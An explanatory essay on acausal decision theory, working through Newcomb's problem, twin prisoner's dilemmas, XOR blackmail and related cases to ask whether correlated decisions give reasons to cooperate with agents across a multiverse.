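# Acausal decision theory and the average value of a multiverse

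## What are acausal decision theory, correlated decisions and a multiverse?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. Its standard advice is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it (its utility), multiplies that number by a probability, and chooses the act with the largest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only what the act would cause matters. Under acausal theories, it can also matter what the act indicates about things the agent cannot affect, or what is settled about them when the act is settled. An acausal reason for an act is one that does not depend on what the act causes.

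The theories agree about nearly all everyday choices. An umbrella keeps the rain off, so taking one is also a good sign that you will stay dry. The theories start to disagree when someone else's decision tends to match yours although neither causes the other, as might happen if you reason alike. Your decisions are then correlated, which means that each is evidence about the other. Among people on Earth, such correlations are usually weak, or other information outweighs them. But if the universe is large enough, it probably holds a great many reasoners like us whom we can never meet, and some philosophers and researchers have concluded that we have reason to take them into account when we choose. One proposal is that we should cooperate with them by serving their values as well as our own. Roko's basilisk, which concerns punishment by a future AI, is a related but much less welcome argument.

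### Two boxes and a twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she guessed that you would take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time. She has now left, and nothing you do will change what is in the box.

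The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. You and the copy sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect without any contact. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the table of what you receive is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

| | Predictor expected one box, or copy cooperates | Predictor expected two boxes, or copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
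| You take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the bottom row pays $1,000 more. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes and for defecting. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin case is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

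### The two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act which, taken as evidence, goes with the best expected outcome. It weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world given that you perform the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the possible states S, U is utility, and P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A. In Newcomb's problem, treating dollars as utility, the values are:

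- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. She also cooperates with an exact copy of herself, because the copy is certain to make the same choice, and she gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate but only $1,000 if they both defect.

CDT has several formulations. The one by Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, is this:

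EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on your act. You have no influence over which K is true, so its probability stays the same whichever act you are considering. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty. If p is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is larger whatever p is. The same calculation, with p as the probability that the copy cooperates, leads a follower of CDT to defect. Her copy does the same, and they get $1,000 each.

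EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. If she is right with probability a, whichever choice is made, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × a and that of taking two is $1,000 × a + $1,001,000 × (1 − a). One box is worth more when a exceeds 0.5005. A very slight correlation can thus be enough to change which choice EDT favours when the correlated outcome has high stakes, which matters for any argument about distant strangers who resemble us only somewhat.

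One-boxers argue that they end up with more money. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem is rigged to reward irrationality, and that once the boxes are filled, even a rich one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can also accept that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while denying that one-boxing is rational afterwards. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

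EDT has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the lesion, but it wouldn't harm your health. EDT seems to require you to abstain, which strikes most people as absurd. Some of its defenders reply that you can already feel the craving, and that once you know about it, smoking gives you no further evidence of the lesion. This "tickle defence" creates a problem for anyone who wants acausal reasons. The philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed it, applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where it leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes.

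### Choosing a procedure, or a whole policy

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a theory on which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. On their functional decision theory (FDT), you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best, given everywhere that function is run or predicted. Two working calculators will both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. You and a good predictor are related in roughly the same way, so when you imagine your procedure returning "one box" you should imagine a matching prediction. A lesion does not compute anything about your choice, so you hold it fixed and smoke. FDT accepts some acausal reasons but rejects others that a simple version of EDT would allow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge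 a large gap in the theory, which is that nobody has a general method for working out which things in the world depend on the output of your procedure. They assume that the agent already knows those dependencies.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and in its later form it shifts the choice from single acts to policies. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation you might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

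EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if f is her policy. She computes this before taking any observation into account, finds the best policy, and then simply carries it out, whatever she observes.

The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. If you learn that the coin came up tails, CDT and EDT tell you to keep your $100, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good. UDT tells you to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless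 Decision Theory* page notes that followers of CDT and EDT would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. However, followers of CDT have a reason to commit themselves only if they can do so early enough to influence the prediction.

Two details of Nesov's story make paying harder to justify. You hear of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to bind yourself, and if reality has many branches, the coin lands the same way in almost all of them. The second detail undercuts the idea that a counterpart of yours somewhere is collecting the $10,000. Without it, the hypothetical winner might actually exist in a multiverse, and paying would start to look like a transfer between real people.

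FDT in particular remains contentious. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, FDT still requires her to leave the $1,000, on the grounds that agents who would leave it are the ones who find the million there. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that taking both boxes is plainly rational in that position, since it guarantees $1,000 more. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a choice by how well agents of that kind fare or by how good the options are for the agent who now has to choose. Updateless reasoning raises the same disagreement. The case for cooperating with an exact copy does not depend on settling it, since followers of EDT, FDT and UDT all cooperate there.

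### What counts as a multiverse

People use "multiverse" for several quite different pictures of reality, and physicists have better grounds for some than for others.

The most modest kind of multiverse is a single space that extends well past what we can see. We see only as far as light has had time to travel since the early universe, and hardly any cosmologist thinks space ends there. Nobody knows whether space is infinite. If it is, and matter is spread through it much as it is here, even very unlikely arrangements of matter should recur somewhere, including people who deliberate just as you do.

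The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, gives a second picture of a multiverse. In this interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight that serves as a probability. Quantum mechanics has excellent experimental support, but the branches belong to one of several interpretations, which ordinary experiments do not distinguish.

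Some versions of inflationary cosmology, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, also imply separate "bubble" universes, perhaps with different physical constants, but these are conjectural. The physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically is even more speculative. Dai suggested taking it as the default setting for a general decision theory since, he argued, we cannot rule it out.

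The arguments here do not require a choice among these kinds of multiverse. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017), which started much of the discussion, uses the word for any reality big enough to contain many agents, including one that is just an infinite space. In a reality that large, it is likely that some agents reason as we do. Causal separation matters because it prevents us from dealing with them in the ordinary ways. You can talk to your neighbours, watch them, reward them and remember what they did last time, and all of that tells you far more about what they will do than your own choice does. Once you know what someone has decided, your own decision gives you no further evidence about it. With agents we can never observe, our own reasoning may be some of the best evidence we have about what they will do.

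### Two things "average value" can mean

A person who hopes to raise the average value across a multiverse might have either of two aims in mind, and they can conflict.

An agent might want to improve the average outcome, meaning how well things go per person, per region of space, or per unit of branch weight. She needs a standard of what makes things go well, such as welfare, and she applies it everywhere. Averages are a natural choice because totals may be infinite, and adding a little to an infinite total does not make it larger.

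Or she might want to serve an average of many agents' values. The agents would all pursue a compromise goal, which is a weighted sum of their utility functions. Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike but want different things should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum. (If the weights are fixed, the sum and the average rank acts the same way, because the average is just the sum divided by the total weight.) The compromise goal doesn't depend on whether what these agents value is good by some further standard.

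Suppose half the agents care only about welfare and half only about untouched wilderness, and someone has a spare plot of land. Farming it would add 2 units of value by the welfare group's values only, and leaving it wild would add 10 by the wilderness group's values only. If she aims for the best average outcome as measured by welfare, she should farm it. If she aims to maximize an equally weighted average of the two groups' values, farming scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and leaving it wild scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should leave it wild, even if she cares only about welfare. This calculation assumes that the two groups' units are comparable, which is hard to justify.

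### The chain of premises

The reasons that concern distant worlds, whether they favour better average outcomes or a compromise goal, rest on four claims:

1. Many agents who reason much as we do exist beyond our causal reach. This is a claim about cosmology and about how often evolution or engineering produces minds like ours.
2. Their decisions are correlated with ours. An exact copy in an identical situation would choose as we do, at least if both of us are deterministic. How far the correlation survives differences in upbringing, biology and values is much less clear.
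3. Correlation without causation gives reasons for action. Followers of CDT deny this. Followers of EDT and FDT accept it, though they disagree about which correlations count.
4. We care what happens where those agents live. If all your concerns are local, then good news from another galaxy, or another branch, gives you nothing to act on. Cooperation also needs the concern to run the other way, because, as Oesterheld observes, we cannot benefit agents who do not care about our part of the multiverse.

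## Why would a choice here count for anything in a world it cannot affect?

Followers of CDT leave a distant agent out of their reasoning if their choices will never affect her, which seems natural. The case for taking her into account begins with a game that involves no distant worlds.

### The donation game

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran a many-player prisoner's dilemma with some of his friends and colleagues. In the simplified version that Oesterheld uses, Hofstadter sends 20 people the same letter, and each replies with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Cooperating adds $2 to each other player's payoff, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about their own bank balance, and Hofstadter tells them that they all think similarly about strange problems like this one.

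If the other 19 players all cooperate, you get 19 × $2 = $38 by cooperating and $43 by defecting. If they all defect, you get nothing by cooperating and $5 by defecting. Defecting also gets you $5 more for any mix in between. But if all 20 players follow this reasoning, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by cooperating.

A follower of EDT also asks what her own choice indicates about the others. Let q be the probability that any one of the other players cooperates if you cooperate, and r the probability that she cooperates if you defect. The expected payoffs are:

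- cooperating: 19 × $2 × q = $38 × q
- defecting: $38 × r + $5

Cooperating is better when q − r is more than 5/38, which means each of the others has to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. If q is 60% and r is 40%, cooperating is worth $22.80 and defecting $20.20. If they are 55% and 45%, cooperating is worth $20.90 and defecting $22.10. With exact copies, q is 1 and r is 0, so cooperating is worth $33 more.

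Your reason to cooperate depends on how much more likely the others are to cooperate given that you do, so being confident that they will cooperate is not enough. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who is very good at predicting replies to these letters. As you hand over your card, he tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You now learn almost nothing more about them from your own choice, and you get $2 if you cooperate or $7 if you defect. If he says something similar to every player, they all have the same reason to defect, and they do worse than if he had kept quiet. An updateless player avoids this by following the policy she would have chosen before hearing the prediction.

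Hofstadter relied on the players' rationality. He compared the game to a division problem: schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and those who do it properly all get 39. If the game also has one rational answer, rational players will all arrive at it, and everyone does better if that answer is C. He called this superrationality. It assumes more than Oesterheld's preferred argument from similarity does, namely that there is a single rational answer and that the players will find it. That may not hold, since philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem even though they are presumably rational.

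Oesterheld argues that a player called Dennis can't exploit the correlation between players' decisions by deciding that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to favour Dennis. They have the same self-serving motive that he has, so if he exempts himself, that is evidence that a player called Dana will exempt herself. The decisions are correlated because the players have similar reasons, and Dennis can't keep the correlation while acting on a reason he wouldn't want the others to share.

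### A copy light-years away

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), describes a case in which the players are exactly alike. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in your rooms. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself. The copy can be so far away that no signal could pass between you before you have both chosen.

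The payoffs are those of the twin case described earlier, and a follower of CDT takes the $1,000. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy. Barring a malfunction, the copy will do whatever you do. If you want some words to appear on its whiteboard, you can write them on yours. Even if someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail.

He also points out that CDT values the options oddly. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the copy will send the million. CDT's formula then gives $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But you know that if you cooperate you will get $1,000,000. You should never expect to get $10,000, yet a follower of CDT uses that figure to decide.

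Carlsmith says that you "control" what the copy does, and he means something fairly specific. You don't alter anything in the copy's room, in the way that you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice. What you do is settle which of two things was true all along. Carlsmith argues that in a deterministic world you have no more power than this over the future either, since the past already determines it, and we still say that people control whether they make a sandwich. His argument depends on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it. (One reader of the essay objected that a deterministic program has only one possible output, so one of the two options was never available.)

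The copy also controls you in the same sense that you control it, because it can say everything about you that you can say about it. Some readers therefore thought the word "control" was misleading. One complained that Carlsmith writes "control" where he means "correlated", since the shared program and inputs explain both choices. Others proposed that the algorithm exercises the control and has two bodies, which is close to the FDT view and makes the case much less spooky. With exact copies, these descriptions all lead to the same choice. They diverge when the other agent's algorithm is only a bit like yours, because then it is unclear whether one algorithm is acting in both places.

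Carlsmith does not think the copy has to be perfect. Small errors in copying, or a red hat in place of a blue one, would probably leave the two choices of button strongly correlated. But he concedes that his sense of control is strongest when the copy would match whatever he did, for whatever reason. If you first played some practice rounds for toy money, choosing on a whim or spinning round with your eyes closed, an exact copy would match you every time. A near-copy would soon stop matching you, though it might match you again when the money was real. Carlsmith still thinks you should cooperate with the near-copy, because the correlation that matters is the one that holds under the real incentives. But "control" is a strained word for that correlation, and with strangers who somewhat resemble us, our choices are only evidence of what they will choose.

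### Dominance

The causal theorist's main objection is that defecting is better whatever the copy does. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a related argument that some people find even more persuasive. If you knew what was in Newcomb's opaque box, you would take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. You already know this, so it seems that you should defer to your better-informed self and take both boxes now. By the same reasoning, you should defect against your copy.

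Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument assumes CDT. To say that one act dominates another, you have to imagine switching acts while holding something else constant, and followers of CDT and FDT disagree about what that should be. A causal theorist holds the prediction constant. To a follower of FDT, this is like imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer to a sum. If she instead holds constant the match between the act and the prediction, taking one box dominates. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between them.

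The dominance argument has a simpler flaw when the other agent is your exact copy. It depends on comparing the two possible outcomes in the table with two that cannot happen, in which you and the copy choose differently. The appeal to a better-informed self also fails, because if you learn what the copy did and it doesn't learn what you did, the two of you have different inputs and you no longer match.

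This simpler reply does not work when the other agent is a stranger. If your choice makes hers only slightly more likely, all four outcomes do occur, and a friend who could see her might truthfully tell you that she has cooperated and that you can safely defect. To resist this argument for defecting, you have to hold that an act's value is what you should expect if you do it. That is the principle behind EDT, and causal theorists reject it. So with strangers, neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

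Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can get some of the benefits of cooperation by committing to it in advance, but this doesn't work with agents in distant worlds. Oesterheld describes a donation game in which Omega will copy you tonight and have you play against the copies tomorrow. A follower of CDT would spend today hypnotising herself into cooperating, because the copies would inherit the change. Agents who already exist in other galaxies are not copies of her future self, so she has no such reason to cooperate with them. The exception is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which some of her counterparts will descend from her present self. Oesterheld thinks this supports a weaker version of his argument.

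The other escape relies on the possibility that you are a simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider that in Newcomb's problem, the predictor might be simulating you to decide whether to fill the box. If you are the simulation, taking only that box would cause the predictor to fill it. Carlsmith works through an example in which you give this a 50% chance, care only about the money that the real you receives, and are 99% confident that both versions of you will take one box. By CDT's own formula, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking two is worth $495,505. But if each version cares only about itself, the simulated one has nothing to gain, and CDT again favours taking two boxes. The idea also doesn't help with a copy in another galaxy, which can match you without simulating you.

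### Managing the news

David Lewis complained that followers of EDT try to manage the news. They choose the act they would be happiest to hear they had performed, even if it only reveals something good that was already true. Cooperating with distant agents can look like a large-scale example of this. You want to live in a multiverse full of cooperators, so you do what people in such a multiverse would do.

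Managing the news is harder than the complaint suggests. Carlsmith imagines that you are 70% sure that your candidate lost yesterday's election. You could refuse to look at the newspaper, or write "Favored Candidate Wins Decisively!" across the front page, but if you are rational you will still be 70% sure that she lost. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which you wake up with no working clock and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late, but many of them run because they know the time. You don't know it, so your running isn't evidence that you are late, and a follower of EDT can run.

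EDT does worse in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would most likely mean that a cosmic ray had struck her, so she takes the $1. Her choice confirms her belief about herself and costs her $99 each time. Her mistake is to treat a statistical regularity in her own behaviour as something she cannot break.

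Someone who cooperates with an exact copy does end up with $1,000,000, so dismissing the choice as "managing the news" is a much weaker objection here. To press it, a causal decision theorist needs a case where an act is real evidence of something good, yet that evidence is clearly no reason to perform the act.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The smoking lesion was supposed to be such a case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Of those with the lesion, 99% get cancer, and of those without it, 1% do. If smoking is a nearly certain sign of the lesion, the expected values under EDT are:

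- refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and here they favour giving up a pleasure that does no harm.

According to the tickle defence, once you notice the craving, smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you will get cancer. Suppose that people who feel the craving get cancer 90% of the time, whether or not they smoke. Smoking then has an expected value of $101,000 and refraining $100,000, so a follower of EDT smokes.

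Oesterheld makes a similar point about a gene that causes both a taste for chewing gum and throat abscesses, where the gum actually protects against the abscesses. The gum-chewers in the study had never heard of the research. If you avoid gum because you have read the study and applied EDT to it, that fully explains your choice, so the choice is very little evidence about your genes. In the same way, a wet lawn is no longer a sign of rain once you know that a sprinkler has been on. Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't want to defend EDT, think the smoking problem is confused and recommend that philosophers stop using it. No follower of EDT would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to mislead them would not exist among them.

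The defence is limited because, as Ahmed notes, it assumes that you can see everything that influences your decision. If the lesion changes your desires in a way you cannot detect, a follower of EDT may still refrain, and Carlsmith considers this a real weakness of the theory. He also sees a tension in trying to make the defence work every time, since the resulting version of EDT might be no different from CDT.

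Eells's two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is an example of this. If knowing your own motives removes the evidence that you have a lesion, why doesn't it also remove the evidence about your copy? The best answer is that you lack different information in the two cases. A craving gives you most of the evidence you could get about the lesion. But knowing your motives isn't enough to predict what the copy will do, because it has the same motives and is still deliberating. You also need the result of that deliberation, which you get only by finishing your own. Oesterheld describes the difference by the source of the correlation. A gene is separate from the decision and influences it, whereas two runs of the same reasoning agree as a matter of logic.

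### XOR blackmail

EDT faces a harder case that self-knowledge does not fix. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 if you received a certain letter. She then sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and would pay, or you have termites and would not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) You receive the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

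| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | Letter comes, you lose $1,000 | No letter, you lose $1,000,000 |
| You would refuse | No letter, you lose nothing | Letter comes, you lose $1,000,000 |

A follower of EDT compares the two cells in which the letter comes. If she pays, she has lost $1,000 and her house is sound, but if she refuses, she has termites, so she pays. But the table's rows show that people who would refuse are never worse off than people who would pay, and are $1,000 better off if the house is sound. If the chance of termites is 1%, the expected loss is $10,990 for those who would pay and $10,000 for those who would refuse. Paying doesn't affect the termites and only ensures that the letter comes when the house is sound.

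Followers of CDT refuse to pay because paying can't get rid of termites. Followers of FDT refuse because the output of their decision procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. The tickle defence does not help EDT, since the agent can know her own mind perfectly and still be unsure whether she has termites.

Carlsmith finds XOR blackmail the most damaging of the cases against EDT. He contrasts it with a case where the predictor writes to you every year, and infests your house if she predicts that you would refuse to pay. Followers of CDT ignore the letter and get termites every year, while followers of EDT pay and get none. Paying seems much more reasonable to him here, although it is just as late to change anything by the time you read the letter. The difference is that whether you would pay affects whether you get termites, through the prediction,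 whereas in XOR blackmail it affects only whether you hear about them.

Johannes Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests a reply for followers of EDT. If the predictor works by simulating you, then when you read the letter you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you could, the simulation would be no use to the predictor. This uncertainty makes your reasoning "more updateless", in Treutlein's words, because you have to consider the problem without knowing where in it you are.

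Whether that is enough to make her refuse depends on how she updates. Suppose that the chance of termites is one half, and that the predictor always runs one simulation of her reading the letter. If she would pay, only the simulation reads the letter when there are termites, but both she and the simulation read it when there are none. If she would refuse, the reverse is true. An agent who gives each possibility extra weight for every reader in it will therefore put the chance of termites at 1/3 if she pays and 2/3 if she refuses, so paying still looks like excellent news. Another agent might update only on the fact that somebody in her position is reading the letter. She learns nothing from this, because the simulation reads it in every case. For her the chance of termites stays at one half whether she pays or not, so she refuses.

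Followers of EDT disagree about which of these is right. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the charge that EDT, combined with updates of this kind, leads people to accept a series of bets on which they are sure to lose, or to bet at odds that don't match their beliefs. Treutlein's point protects EDT from this blackmailer only on some views about how to reason when you don't know which observer you are, and only if the blackmailer works by simulation.

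A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argued that a blackmailer could single out the followers of any theory, so losing to one proves little against that theory. The predictor checks only whether you would pay, though the objection would be a good one if she checked which theory you followed. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it.

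The case gives anyone interested in distant worlds a reason to be careful about which correlations to act on. Followers of FDT can ignore the good news about termites and still cooperate with a copy, because the copy's choice comes from the same reasoning as theirs, while the presence of termites doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. But they can't count an agent as a partner merely because her behaviour happens to correlate with theirs. Followers of EDT can, but acting on such correlations also leads them to pay the blackmailer.

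### If the past already determines your choice

Kment thinks both sides are partly right. He accepts that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT, and he uses some bets that Ahmed devised as evidence against CDT. In one, you are certain that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and your winnings depend on whether yesterday's state and the laws guarantee that you keep it down.

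| | They guarantee that you keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You have no causal influence over the past or the laws, and raising your arm is $9 better in either column, so the standard versions of CDT say you should raise it. But you know that if you raise it, the past did not guarantee that you would keep it down, and you will lose $1. If you keep it down, you will win $1, so it seems obvious that you should. This argument for raising your arm has the same structure as the dominance argument for taking two boxes, but its conclusion is much less attractive.

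Kment argues that we should hold fixed the facts that our decisions don't causally affect, as CDT requires, but should assess each act only on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In Ahmed's bet, raising your arm is incompatible with a past that guarantees you won't, so you should never have considered winning the $10. Kment's theory combines EDT and CDT. You assess your options as EDT does on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine your act, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. An act's final value is a weighted average of the two results, with weights that depend on how likely you think it is that those facts determine your act.

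Not everyone agrees that CDT needs replacing. Some philosophers hold that in a deterministic world, the past would have been different had you acted differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that on this view, a version of CDT can give Ahmed's verdicts. Kment answers with a slightly reworded bet, in which this version of CDT again favours raising your arm.

On Kment's theory, someone in the position of Carlsmith's AI system should cooperate. It knows that its program and inputs determine its choice, so it should reason as EDT directs. For people, the answer depends on what they believe about physics. Suppose that the other 19 players in the donation game are exact copies of you, and that the weight on the EDT assessment is simply w, your degree of confidence that the unaffected facts determine your act. Cooperating is $33 better on the EDT assessment and $5 worse on the CDT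 one, so it comes out ahead when 33w is more than 5 × (1 − w). That again means that w must exceed 5/38, or about 13%. (Being unsure whether determinism is true is a separate matter from being unsure which decision theory is right, although the arithmetic can look much the same.)

Awkwardly, a little randomness in your brain could make Kment's theory agree with CDT, even if you and your copy still matched 99% of the time. A convinced determinist, meanwhile, would seem to face the same problem with XOR blackmail as EDT does. Kment claims only to have dealt with the cases he discusses, and he accepts that his account may not resolve other counterexamples to CDT.

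### From copies to strangers

We have nothing to gain from trading with exact copies of us if they want exactly what we want, and they may be extremely far away. Acausal reasons can matter much in practice only if they also apply under much weaker correlations, such as those we might have with agents who hold other values.

The more players there are, the smaller the gap between q and r needs to be. With n other players, it has to exceed $5 / ($2 × n), which is a quarter of a percentage point for 1,000 others and two and a half billionths for a billion. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us on the decision to cooperate. If that still leaves a billion whose decisions are correlated with ours, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. In the donation game, they would bring us $20 million,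 at a cost of $5.

Oesterheld argues that this is usually not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward swamps every other consideration. If you draw a great many balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue, you will almost certainly get some blue ones. Likewise, many small and mostly independent chances of extra cooperation make some extra cooperation very likely. But if all those distant decisions depended on one shared feature of how minds work, which we might have got wrong, the result would depend on a single gamble.

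The threshold also falls only because each cooperator gives $2 to every other player, however many there are. If she instead had a fixed $38 to divide among them, the gap would have to be 13 points whether there were 20 players or a billion. Cooperation across a multiverse resembles the original game to the extent that many agents care about the same things, because something good that happens here counts in full for everyone who cares that it happens. Large numbers help much less when an act serves only a few agents.

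The tickle defence raises a further difficulty. With an exact copy, you can learn how the deliberation comes out only by completing it. But a stranger's resemblance to you may consist mostly in traits you can observe in yourself beforehand, such as a cooperative temperament or a weakness for clever arguments. Once you notice that you find the case for cooperating persuasive, you have learned most of what you can about how such strangers will react to it, and going on to cooperate may add little evidence. Some correlation could remain if their deliberation shares steps with yours whose outcome neither of you can foresee. However, this remaining correlation has to exceed the threshold by itself, and it could be far smaller than the overall resemblance between you.

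A follower of EDT can accept any remaining correlation, however small, provided that enough agents share it. FDT also requires the stranger to be running some of the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect match weakens the dependence without removing it, but they don't say by how much. At gaps of a few billionths, even the sign of the correlation is open to doubt, since a slight tendency for some agents to do the opposite of what we do would count against cooperating. Oesterheld thinks a negative correlation is implausible overall, because learning that one such agent had cooperated would normally raise your estimate of how many others do.

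## Does uncertainty about decision theory favour acausal reasoning in a large world?

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right, but isn't sure, should not ignore distant agents. An altruist here cares about good and bad outcomes wherever they occur. If CDT is true, only the local effects of her choice matter, but if EDT is true, it also matters that her choice in a large world is evidence about a vast number of lives. A small chance that EDT is true might therefore be enough to settle what she should do.

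### The Moral Newcomb problem

Their example is Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B is opaque and contains either ten doses or nothing, depending on the prediction.

| | Box B holds ten doses | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take B only | 10 lives saved | 0 lives saved |
| You take both | 11 lives saved | 1 life saved |

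As before, CDT favours taking both boxes and EDT favours taking one. Suppose that many other agents face similar problems, and that their choices are correlated with yours. Taking one box is then evidence that they do too, and that each of them saves ten people rather than one. An altruist who follows EDT counts all those lives, so her stakes grow with the number of such agents. On CDT the stakes are still one life, because you have no effect on what the others do.

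As an illustration, suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that the other agents are exact copies of you. If EDT is true, taking one box is better by 10 − 1 = 9 lives per agent, counting yourself. If CDT is true, it is worse by one life. Your credence (your degree of belief) is 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT. You weight what is at stake on each theory by your credence in it, and with n agents you get:

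- in favour of one box: 0.01 × 9 × n = 0.09n
- in favour of two boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

One box comes out ahead once there are more than 11 agents.

MacAskill and colleagues use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which brings the threshold to 11.25 agents. They also consider much weaker correlations. If your taking one box makes each of the others just one percentage point more likely to do so, each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes, and you need 1,025 of them to break even. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 human lives in the future. If only one in a trillion of those people faced a problem like this and were correlated with you to that degree, that would still be 10,000 people. So this version of the argument works without a multiverse, provided the future is long.

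In "The Evidentialist's Wager", MacAskill et al. conclude that an altruist who is unsure about decision theory should typically act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT. They think the same argument works for FDT.

### Whether to hedge at all

The calculation above is a form of hedging. A theory that you think is probably false changes what you do, because so much is at stake if it is true. We hedge about facts, for example when we buy insurance, but it is less clear that we should hedge about what rationality requires. If CDT is correct, perhaps you should take both boxes, however much you doubt it.

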